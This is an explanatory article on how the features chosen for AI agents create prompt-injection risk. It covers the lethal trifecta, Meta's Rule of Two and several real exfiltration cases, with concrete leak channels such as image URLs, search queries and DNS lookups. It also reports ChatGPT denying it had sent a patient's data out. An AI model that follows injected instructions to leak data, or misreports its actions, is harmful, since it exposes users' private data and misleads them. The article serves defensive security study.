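# How Product Choices About What an AI Agent Can Do Become Security Decisions

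## What does it mean for a product decision to be a security decision?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools to read data and act on a user's behalf. Its developer has to decide its scope, meaning the tasks, data sources and actions that the product gives it. This is a security decision as well as a product decision, because agents read text that strangers wrote and sometimes follow instructions in it as though they came from the user. Companies mostly treat it as a product question about what users would find helpful.

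Suppose a company builds a mail assistant that only summarizes each new message. Users notice that the summaries lack background. When a message mentions a revised contract, for example, the model hasn't seen the earlier versions. So the company lets the assistant search old mail. The summaries improve, and the assistant begins to suggest answers, which users have to copy into replies by hand. They ask for the assistant to send replies itself, and the company allows it.

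These requests are reasonable. Dust, which makes workplace assistants, called email sending "one of our most requested capabilities" when it announced the feature in its changelog note *Gmail Integration*. Until then, its product could only read, search and draft emails.

Now suppose a stranger sends the user an email with hidden instructions for the assistant. While the assistant can only summarise, the likely worst result is a false summary. Once it can also search, the same email might make it find a salary letter, though the letter would still appear on the user's own screen. Once it can send email, it could send the letter to the stranger. Adding the ability to send makes incoming email far more dangerous, even though the engineers changed nothing in the summary feature.

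Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical "Email-Bot" with the same features, and adds that an attacker could also use it to send phishing messages to the user's friends. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes a developer who wants an assistant only to summarise mail but picks a ready-made extension that can also send it. OWASP classes the unneeded sending function itself as a vulnerability. One remedy it suggests is to use an extension that can only read mail.

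Real assistants have gained abilities in much the same order. According to an early Anthropic help page, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, Claude could search a mailbox and answer questions about it but could not create or modify emails. Anthropic added sending in August 2026. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* called the earlier lack of this feature a "notable omission". OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) list new write abilities for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox on 27 March, and on 8 April an Outlook app that can read a shared mailbox and send mail from it. The notes from those two weeks list these changes alongside other product updates, including a tidier mobile sidebar and support for car dashboards.

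According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks the user before sending each message. In Auto mode, an automated check looks for risky actions instead, but Anthropic warns that the check can miss them.

### The parts of an agent

A tool is an action the model can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. When the model's output includes a tool call, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

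Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to any compatible agent. In the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model picks which ones to call based on the context and the user's request. So a user who asks for a summary does not choose whether the agent also runs a search or sends a message. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but leaves the design of that step to each product.

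A connector is a bundle of tools that links an agent to an outside service such as Slack or Dropbox. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* gives the example of a calendar connector with separate tools to retrieve, create and edit events. It also distinguishes connecting the service from permitting the agent to use particular tools on it, two steps that users easily confuse. Many people, tired of permission screens, will allow everything once and forget about it. Someone who wanted help finding a meeting may then have an agent that can also invite outsiders to meetings.

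A session is one run of an agent with a single working context, and it ends when the product clears that context. The context holds everything the model reads before producing its next output, including the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. An email the agent opened at the start of a session can therefore still affect what it does with a different tool an hour later. MCP has no session at the protocol level, so the product's designers have to decide when to clear the context.

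An outbound channel is any way for information to leave the system. Sending mail is the obvious example. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) also counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click, because the web address can carry text to the server that receives the request. The search-only mail assistant may therefore already have had an outbound channel, if its summaries could display images from outside servers.

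### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Untrusted input is any text or image that reaches the model and could have come from someone other than the user or operator. Prompt injection happens when such input contains hidden instructions and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database.

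The analogy with SQL injection helps only up to a point, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine treats commands and data differently, which lets a programmer guarantee that no input ever runs as a command. A language model makes no such distinction, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. If a recruiter uses a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's as tokens in the same sequence.

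Developers do use software that labels the text in the sequence as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. They also train the model to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's, and the user's ahead of anything in a tool's output. But this ranking is a learned tendency, and nothing in how the model works prevents it from following instructions that the labels should lead it to ignore.

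*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well several models keep track of where text comes from. It used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which source the model is attributing a piece of text to. The probes were trained on passages that were identical except for their labels, so they could learn only the effect of a label. When text sounded like a user but carried a tool's label, the probes still mostly classified it as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where they measured the most.

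Newer models have the same weakness. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) tested six frontier models. When an attacker planted a task in a tool's output, the models carried it out 63% to 104% as often as when the user asked for it directly. The attacker could insert any text, which some real tools would filter, so the figures describe the models more than any finished product.

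There is some disagreement about whether this can be fixed. David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Edelman and colleagues point out that working out who wrote what is easy in principle, since the labels are there to read, and that models fail at it because they are rarely penalized for using a sloppier method in ordinary training conversations. Better training might therefore fix much of the problem, but not all of it, because an email can mislead an agent without pretending to come from the user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real attacks as a kind of social engineering, in which plausible business messages ask for plausible things, and detecting such a message is about as hard as detecting a lie.

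### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave a name to the combination that makes prompt injection costly. An agent has the lethal trifecta when it has all of these together:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted input
- an outbound channel through which data could reach an attacker

The finished mail assistant has all three properties. Its mailbox contains both private data and untrusted input, since anyone who knows the address can send it text, and its sending feature can carry data out. Willison argues that the danger lies in the combination. An agent that reads hostile web pages has little to leak if it holds nothing private, and a stranger can't influence an agent that reads only its owner's words, even if it holds secrets. He singled out MCP because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, so no single vendor has chosen the combination or can fix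 it. Meta later drew on the idea for its Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three similar properties in one session.

The trifecta concerns data theft, but prompt injection can do other damage. An agent can follow an attacker's instructions to delete files without leaking any data. The phishing messages in Meta's example require no private data beyond a list of contacts.

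### The claim to be tested

All this suggests that when a product team chooses which tasks an assistant handles, it also decides who can influence the assistant and what they can obtain. The task determines what the agent must read, and so whose writing reaches the model. An assistant that sorts customer complaints reads text from any customer, while one that answers questions from a handbook reads text only from the people who can edit the handbook. The data and tools that come with the task determine what a successful attacker gets. OpenAI's security engineers use a similar pairing, in which an attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

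A feature can also determine when a stranger has influence over an agent. Since 25 August 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes, some ChatGPT subscribers have been able to set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives. The sender of a message therefore helps decide when the agent runs, quite possibly while the user is asleep. OpenAI's examples are harmless, such as summarising an email announcing that registration has opened, and actions that require approval wait until the user has reviewed them.

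An agent's scope determines the worst an attacker could achieve, but not how often attacks work. David C says designers should assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to search the user's mailbox or send from it, because the user wouldn't let the stranger do either.

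The most damage an agent's features allow matters little if attacks almost never cause it. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that another safeguard checks for sensitive information being sent out. If models refused reliably enough, or if users reliably caught bad actions when asked to approve them, a company could add features freely and rely on those defences for security. The claim that product decisions are security decisions therefore depends on how well those defences work in practice.

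### Two other meanings of scope

People also use "scope" for the topics that a model will discuss. A bank may tell its assistant to decline medical questions, and every major developer trains its models to refuse help with serious crimes. Such limits do little against prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants the model to do something ordinary. In one of their tests, Edelman and colleagues drew the attacker's tasks and the user's tasks from the same pool, which included forwarding an email and adding a meeting to a calendar. A list of forbidden topics could not have blocked the attacker's requests without blocking the user's too, because the only thing wrong with the attacker's requests was who had made them. For this reason, developers measure refusal of malicious requests separately from robustness to prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example,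 reports them as different evaluations.

Scope is also distinct from capability, meaning how good the model is at its work. Whether a model can forward someone's mail depends on whether it has access to a mailbox, not on how capable it is. A more capable model is also not necessarily safer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the differences followed model family and training method more closely than capability.

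The same model can also resist attacks well in one product and badly in another. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which show that none of 200 attacks succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The two settings differ in more than their scope, so scope alone doesn't explain the gap. Newer models resist better, and The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Yet when Edelman and colleagues tested Opus 5, it carried out planted tasks about as often as the user's own.

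## How do ordinary features combine into a data leak?

An attack that steals the salary letter through the finished mail assistant has to pass several access checks. The mail server accepts the stranger's email like any other message. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent opens that email along with the rest. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it calls the search tool. The mail service confirms that the request carries the user's credentials and returns the letter, which is now in the agent's context with the stranger's text. The model then calls the sending tool, and the mail service checks the same credentials again and sends the letter.

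Every access check in this example worked correctly. Anyone may write to the user, and the user may search the mailbox and send mail to any address. The checks establish which account is acting, but not who wanted the action. Microsoft (2025) points out that such attacks rely on the application having the same access permissions as its user. Those permissions also make the assistant useful, since the user wants help with everything in the mailbox.

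*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a company with several agents can lose money in a similar way. A user authorises a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The coordinating agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that text in an email caused the call.

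### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, let users name a file for debugging output. So that the compiler could also collect usage statistics, engineers gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

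The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the engineers who licensed it, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy insists that the code for debugging output was correct when the engineers wrote it, and "became wrong when we added home files license". To foresee the problem, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, the mail assistant's summary feature became dangerous when the company added the ability to send mail.

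Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Tymshare had first tried a simpler fix that let the compiler switch explicitly between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

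Agents are harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so engineers could tie the user's authority to it, but a model receives the stranger's words and the user's in one sequence. *Authorization Architectures* adds that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, and that its authority may pass through several people, agents and services. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only limit the damage from a confused model.

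Some researchers define "confused deputy" more narrowly, and the definition affects which fix a team will choose. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it as an agent that uses permissions its user lacks. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them from a database that the employee can't open. A team can prevent this by making the agent act with the employee's permissions. But this fix wouldn't stop the mail assistant from leaking the salary letter, because the assistant already acts with its user's permissions.

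*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the problem broadly enough to cover the mail assistant: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *DelegateGuard* (2026) cites a similar finding for groups of agents. In the OMNI-LEAK study, private data leaked between agents even with access control in place.

### The confinement problem

Access control determines which programs can read data, but a program that has read the data may still pass it on. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could give confidential data to a program and be sure the program would not send it to the program's owner. He assumed that the system already prevented all unauthorised access. The data could still leak because the customer had given the program access to it. He also noted that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a badly done job, which produces wrong outputs.

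Lampson worried about programs whose owners might want to steal data. The mail assistant's maker is honest, and the stranger influences the assistant from outside. But in both cases, the customer needs some assurance that a program holding private data can't send it to the wrong person.

The surest rule would forbid a confined program to call any other program, but Lampson considered this "quite impractical". His more usable rule is that when a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. For an agent, this means confining its tools as well. Removing the mail tool does little good if the agent can pass the letter to a translation tool with unrestricted web access.

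He sorted the possible leaks by the channel they use. Some use storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later. Others use legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services. The owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Still others use covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed.

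Web requests are much like the bill, because a server must receive a page's address, including any data in it, to return the page.

### Outbound channels that do not look like sending

A team listing an agent's outbound channels will probably think first of email and chat messages. Several other channels belong to features that seem to be only for reading or display:

- A loaded image. The user's browser requests an outside image as soon as it displays the answer, so, as Microsoft notes, data in the image's address can leave without any action from the user. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Images in those emails could leak data when the user opened them.
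- A requested web address. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so an attacker who runs the site can read whatever an address contains. The agent may make the request in the background, where the user never notices it.
- A link preview. An ordinary link leaks data only if the user clicks it. But apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a preview of any link in a message, and PromptArmor, a security company, warns that this makes the same kind of request with no click.
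- A search query. In September 2025, the search tool in Notion's new agent accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. According to Willison, a researcher showed that the tool could carry a team's client list to an outside server.
- A domain-name lookup. Before contacting a website, a computer looks up the site's name to find its numerical address, and the name itself can contain data. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's environment for running code blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed these lookups. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

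Link previews can create an outbound channel without any change to the agent. A company that makes its assistant available in Slack to give users another place to chat also adds a way for data to leave if Slack fetches previews of the assistant's links.

Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a leak, either. In a demonstration by Check Point Research, a user uploaded laboratory results to a custom version of ChatGPT that posed as a doctor. The patient's name and the model's medical assessment went to an outside server. When asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

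Listing every channel that could leak data may be impossible. Microsoft points out that an attacker who can observe whether an agent has called a certain tool can learn one bit of information from that alone. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested that a customer willing to accept some leakage could limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

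### Counting the paths

The number of possible leak paths grows quickly as an agent gains features. Suppose an agent has *u* sources of untrusted input, *p* sources of private data and *o* outbound channels. Any untrusted source might make the agent send data from any private source through any channel, so there are *u* × *p* × *o* possible paths.

| Illustrative agent | Untrusted sources | Private sources | Ways out | Paths |
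|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| With a connector that reads outside text and sends | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 |
| With a connector that also holds private data | 5 | 6 | 3 | 90 |

The first connector adds 35 paths. Twenty run from an old untrusted source to the new way out, ten run from the new source to an old way out, and five both start and end at the connector. All 35 take private data from other features, so a tester who tried the connector by itself would find no leaks.

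The connector in the last row supplies all three parts by itself. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code repositories, and publish changes that exposed what it had read in them.

Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, built something close to the first connector. Their MCP weather server supplied both the hostile instructions and the channel for sending data out. A separate banking server supplied the private data, the balance of one author's own account. The two servers could not communicate directly, so the agent carried the balance from one to the other. The attack depended on the user, because Claude Desktop asked for approval before every tool call. Croce and South assumed that users would accept because the requests looked like ordinary personalisation.

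In their view, each new server "exponentially expands the attack surface". The number of paths here grows more slowly, but doubling all three numbers still multiplies it by eight.

The count measures how much there is to review rather than the chance of a leak, since some paths are much easier to exploit than others and a product may already block some of them. It also leaves out longer routes, such as one in which the agent saves a stranger's text in a note and reads the note a week later. Still, it gives a rough idea of which removals would help most. Removing one of the original agent's two ways out would eliminate 20 of its 40 paths, while removing one of its five private sources would eliminate only eight. Reducing any of the three numbers to zero would eliminate every path.

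### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two requires much the same thing, that at least one of the three parts be missing. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

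An agent that needs all three in one session should not run on its own. At a minimum, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation".

The rule covers more than the lethal trifecta does. "Changing state" means altering something outside the model, for example by deleting a file or overwriting a setting, so [C] covers damage as well as theft. Property [B] includes sensitive systems, not just private data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change because he considers some of the other attacks "even nastier" than data theft.

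Meta shows how the rule would protect its hypothetical Email-Bot. The bot could give up [A] by reading mail only from trusted senders, or [B] by running in a test environment with no real data. Or it could restrict [C] by sending only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Meta also sketches designs for a travel assistant, a web researcher and a coding agent.

The limit applies to a whole session because text the agent has read stays in its context. A hostile web page can still influence the agent even if the agent closes the browser before opening the user's files. Starting a new session removes that influence, unless the agent has saved the page's text somewhere it will read again.

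An agent may also change its combination of properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts with [A] and [C], browsing the internet without access to anything sensitive. It then makes a "one-way switch", losing the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the context would then contain both private data and text from strangers, and restoring communication would give an attack a way to send the data out. By Meta's definition of [C], the agent should also lose the power to change those internal systems, though Meta mentions only communication. Meta does not detail how to make such switches safely, but advises developers to check that an attack can never complete the chain from [A] through [B] to [C].

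Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, the spread of spam, or less serious results of prompt injection such as false statements in an answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also expects some popular uses to be hard to fit within the rule, such as background tasks where stopping for human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs.

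### Can two properties still do harm?

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison first praised the rule, but later objected to this label for agents that combine untrusted input with the power to change state. He argued that such an agent can do harm even without access to private data or private systems. He added that making an exception for this pair would fix the problem but spoil the rule's simplicity.

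Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system. An agent without [B] can therefore write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as a sandbox cut off from the company's live systems. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

This answers much of the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose an agent reads public comments and posts replies from a company's official account. It holds no private data, so a team might conclude that it has only [A] and [C]. But a stranger who controlled it could publish a false announcement in the company's name. On Ayzenberg's reading, the official account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. The team will recognize this only if it considers what an attacker could damage as well as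 read.

His reply is also about harm to the agent's own user. An agent that posts to forums from a disposable account might not endanger anything its user cares about, but it could still spam thousands of other people.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that any real harm from prompt injection must involve either private data going to an unauthorised destination or untrusted content triggering a capability that the agent was never given. That seems too narrow for agents with broad permissions. A file assistant that can delete any file could erase the wrong folder on a stranger's instructions, using only the capability its developer gave it.

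OpenAI's source-and-sink approach avoids the dispute about [B] because it treats untrusted content combined with a potentially dangerous action as a risk. But it flags a great many agents, including most that read the web and can follow a link, so a team would still need something like [B] to decide which to worry about most.

Combining untrusted input with private data can also cause harm when the agent can't take actions. A hostile email might make a summary show the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the user might then pay the wrong account. The harm from false information in an answer depends on what the user does with it, though Meta counts false information among the less serious outcomes.

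Despite his objection, Willison thought there was a strong case for the Rule of Two as "the best practical advice" while developers lack reliable defences against prompt injection.

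## Which data leaks followed from features that products added?

Security researchers have shown that private data could leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's MCP server, ChatGPT's deep research, Notion 3.0 and Microsoft Copilot Cowork. In each product, a useful feature completed the lethal trifecta. Some of these companies could probably have found the problem by reviewing that feature alone, while others would have had to review several features together. Microsoft already knew of the danger in Copilot.

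### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot about a project, it searches the files, internal sites, chats and email that the employee can open, and adds relevant passages to the model's context. Including email makes the answers much more useful, since many decisions are recorded nowhere else, but it also brings in text from anyone who has emailed the employee.

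In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from outside could make Copilot leak data, a flaw they called EchoLeak. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), any sender could have done this without the employee clicking anything. The leak happened when the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search returned the hostile email along with internal documents (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

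The attacker could get anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the earlier conversation and the documents the search had found. An employee who asked about a planned merger might therefore have exposed the merger documents.

Copilot could not send email by itself, so a list of its actions would have shown no obvious way for data to leave. The data left when the employee's browser automatically loaded an image in Copilot's answer. Microsoft had restricted the sites from which images could load, but the permitted list included one of its own Teams services, which would fetch outside addresses on request.

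Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The fix took five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long for such a flaw. According to Gruss in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found more problems in May. Finding the right teams within Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them caused part of the delay.

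Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June 2025. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are for an attack that needs no account and no help from the user. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

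It is less clear what the fix removed from the product. Reddy and Gujral write that the patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, and that Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming content. They acknowledge that an assistant may miss relevant information if it ignores outside mail. That mail would contain most of what a sales team wants to ask about, because its customers all write from outside the company.

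Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* also mentions a setting that stops Copilot from reading external email, and attributes the risk to the default configuration. But Ravia wrote that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Both could be right if Microsoft added the setting as part of the fix.

The decision to search outside email together with internal documents completed the combination needed for the leak. Anyone reviewing email search would have found strangers' text and private data in the same context. They could easily have missed that data could leave through images, because displaying images was a feature of the chat window.

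But Microsoft had anticipated the danger and built a classifier to detect prompt injection, a filter for outside links and the restriction on images. It had also fixed a similar leak in the same product in July 2024, which *Trust No AI* (2024) describes. An email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link, but the data left only if the user clicked the link. EchoLeak is therefore better evidence that such defences can fail than that reviewers never notice the combination.

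### The GitHub MCP server

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its MCP server lets an agent work with repositories, issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes). GitHub's suggested uses include having AI help triage bugs, which means sorting new reports by type and urgency.

Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue in an ordinary public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration, using repositories created for the test, in which a user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public project. One issue contained an attacker's instructions. The agent then read the user's private repositories and put information about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America into a pull request on the public project, where anyone could read it.

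The user could have stopped the leak by refusing one of Claude Desktop's approval prompts, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to always allow tool calls.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, because the server's code had no flaw. GitHub has since added several protections, though only one of them would clearly have stopped the demonstration:

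- Secret scanning. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began blocking tool calls to public repositories that contain credentials, such as passwords and access keys. GitHub warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. A salary, for example, would still get through.
- Text cleaning. By December, GitHub (2025) was removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. Instructions in plain sight would survive the cleaning.
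- Lockdown mode. This optional setting, announced with the text cleaning, hides public content from the agent unless its author has permission to change the project's code. An issue from a stranger would never reach the model.

Lockdown mode limits the product considerably. GitHub's documentation lists tasks that need the mode turned off, including triaging issues from all users, detecting spam and producing public reports on a project's activity. Triage is one of the uses GitHub offers the server for. If a project invites bug reports from the public, an agent can't sort them without reading text the public wrote.

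Invariant Labs proposed a different restriction, which would limit the agent to one repository per session. The agent could still triage a public project's issues, but it could not open private repositories in the same session. The limit would also rule out tasks that need more than one repository, such as tracing a bug through a public application and the private library it depends on.

The decision to offer all three parts in one connector completed the combination, so a review of the whole connector could have found the problem. A review of each tool separately would probably have missed it, because opening a pull request is ordinary for a developer's assistant.

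GitHub also left part of the decision to users. The server's setup instructions tell them to enable the permissions they "feel comfortable granting". If a user had given the agent access only to public repositories, it would have had no private code to leak. But a user deciding what the agent should be able to read might not consider who else could influence it.

### ChatGPT deep research with connectors

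Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and a user's connected services to answer one question, often for more than ten minutes, and then writes a report. Users could also add their own connectors, but OpenAI required each one to offer exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". This kept the agent from using custom tools that could directly change or delete data.

*How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, tested whether data could still leave through a connector that followed the rule. The test used a custom connector that recorded every query it received, enabled together with Linear, a service for tracking work. Planted instructions made ChatGPT send information from Linear tickets to the custom connector. One query combined details of a live service with credentials that ChatGPT had found in several tickets.

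In this arrangement, anyone who could write a ticket in Linear could plant text in the model's context. So could the maker of a connector, because the connector's description of its tools also enters that context. An attacker could reach whatever data the user had connected, such as Outlook email, and possibly the memories that ChatGPT stores about the user.

The way out was the search query itself, which went to a server that someone else could control.

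Some data would move between sources even without an attacker. OpenAI told users in its documentation that ChatGPT can use information from connectors when it searches the web. A researcher does the same when they read about a client in one source and look them up in another, and a deep research agent that couldn't do this would be much less useful. An attacker's instructions only change which data the agent sends and where.

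One Linear ticket in the test accidentally still contained instructions from an older experiment on a different agent, and ChatGPT appeared to start looking for a Slack tool to post a message.

Embrace The Red reported no fix for the movement of data between connectors, which OpenAI had documented as normal behaviour. The product therefore lost no features, and users had to decide which sources were safe to enable together. The blog advises them not to combine sensitive sources with ones they have little reason to trust. The search-and-fetch rule had already prevented users' own connectors from taking actions, which limited damage to data but did not limit leaks.

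OpenAI did fix a related leak in the same product, ShadowLeak, in early August 2025, after researchers reported it in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email to a user's Gmail account made the research agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside website. The attack used web browsing, so it didn't require the user to install a connector.

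The leak between connectors resulted mainly from the choice to let users combine several sources in one research run. Someone reviewing a single connector would have found two tools for retrieving data and perhaps stopped there. A more careful reviewer would have asked who receives the queries and what else the agent might know when it writes them. OpenAI could not answer the second question for any particular connector, because the answer depended on what each user enabled.

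### Notion 3.0

Teams use Notion to keep documents and databases. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, introduced agents that could draft documents, update databases and automate work across connected services. In one example from Thurrott's *Notion 3.0 Arrives With AI Agents*, an agent gathers customer feedback from Slack, Notion and email and turns it into recommendations. Agents could also search the web for information missing from the workspace.

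The day after the release, Willison wrote about the leak through Notion's search tool, which accepted web addresses as well as search terms. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes how the security company CodeIntegrity demonstrated it with a PDF that looked like a report on customer feedback. When a user uploaded the file and asked for a summary, the agent followed instructions hidden in it.

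This attack needed more help from the user than EchoLeak did, because someone had to upload the file. But people routinely upload documents from customers, suppliers and job applicants, and they often want a summary first. The attack could expose the content of the team's workspace. In the demonstration, the agent sent out the names of client companies and the revenue from each.

Notion responded within days. It improved its detection of hidden instructions and began asking users to approve links that were suspicious or written by the model. It also let administrators turn off the agents' web access.

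Willison had suggested a narrower short-term fix, stopping the search tool from accepting web addresses. This would have closed the demonstrated path whatever the model did, but the tool could no longer have opened pages by address. Notion kept the feature and added interruptions for users, which made protection depend partly on Notion recognising a suspicious link and on the user refusing it. An administrator who wants more certainty can turn off web access, but then loses web research too.

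Notion now offers an option between these two, which lets administrators restrict the addresses agents can visit. Its security guide makes Notion responsible for "AI Agent safety" and the customer responsible for "External content settings", and warns that no system is perfectly protected. It also recommends larger models for work with sensitive data or outside content, because smaller ones are more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

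Asking users for approval did not protect them from a later attack through a different channel. hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026) summarises a PromptArmor report in which an uploaded CV made Notion AI insert an image into a page. Notion asked whether the user trusted the image's address only after the browser had requested it.

The decision to let the search tool accept web addresses completed the combination in September. Of the five products, this may be the one where reviewing a single feature had the best chance of finding the problem. A reviewer could have noticed that a search term goes to the search provider, while a request for an address goes to whoever runs that website. The reviewer would also have known that the agent could read the workspace, because that was the main purpose of the release.

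Even so, a team could have missed the problem by looking for the wrong things. According to The Decoder, CodeIntegrity defined the lethal trifecta as agents, tool access and long-term memory. A system can have all three without any way to send data to a stranger, and a checklist based on them would not prompt a reviewer to ask where a search query goes.

### Microsoft Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out tasks in Microsoft 365. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) lists abilities including sending email, posting in Teams, scheduling meetings and reorganising files. Cowork asks the user before taking sensitive actions such as sending a message, unless the user is the recipient. Microsoft presumably considered those messages harmless, and users would find it annoying to approve routine ones such as a weekly summary.

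PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed in May 2026 that the exception allowed files to leak. In the demonstration, the hostile text was in a skill, a file of instructions for doing a task. The user had found the skill online and uploaded it. PromptArmor's guide lists many other ways outsiders' text can reach the agent, including emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, web pages and Teams messages from guests.

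The agent could read nearly everything the user could open in Microsoft 365. It could also get links that let anyone who had them download files without signing in. It put such links into image URLs in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files.

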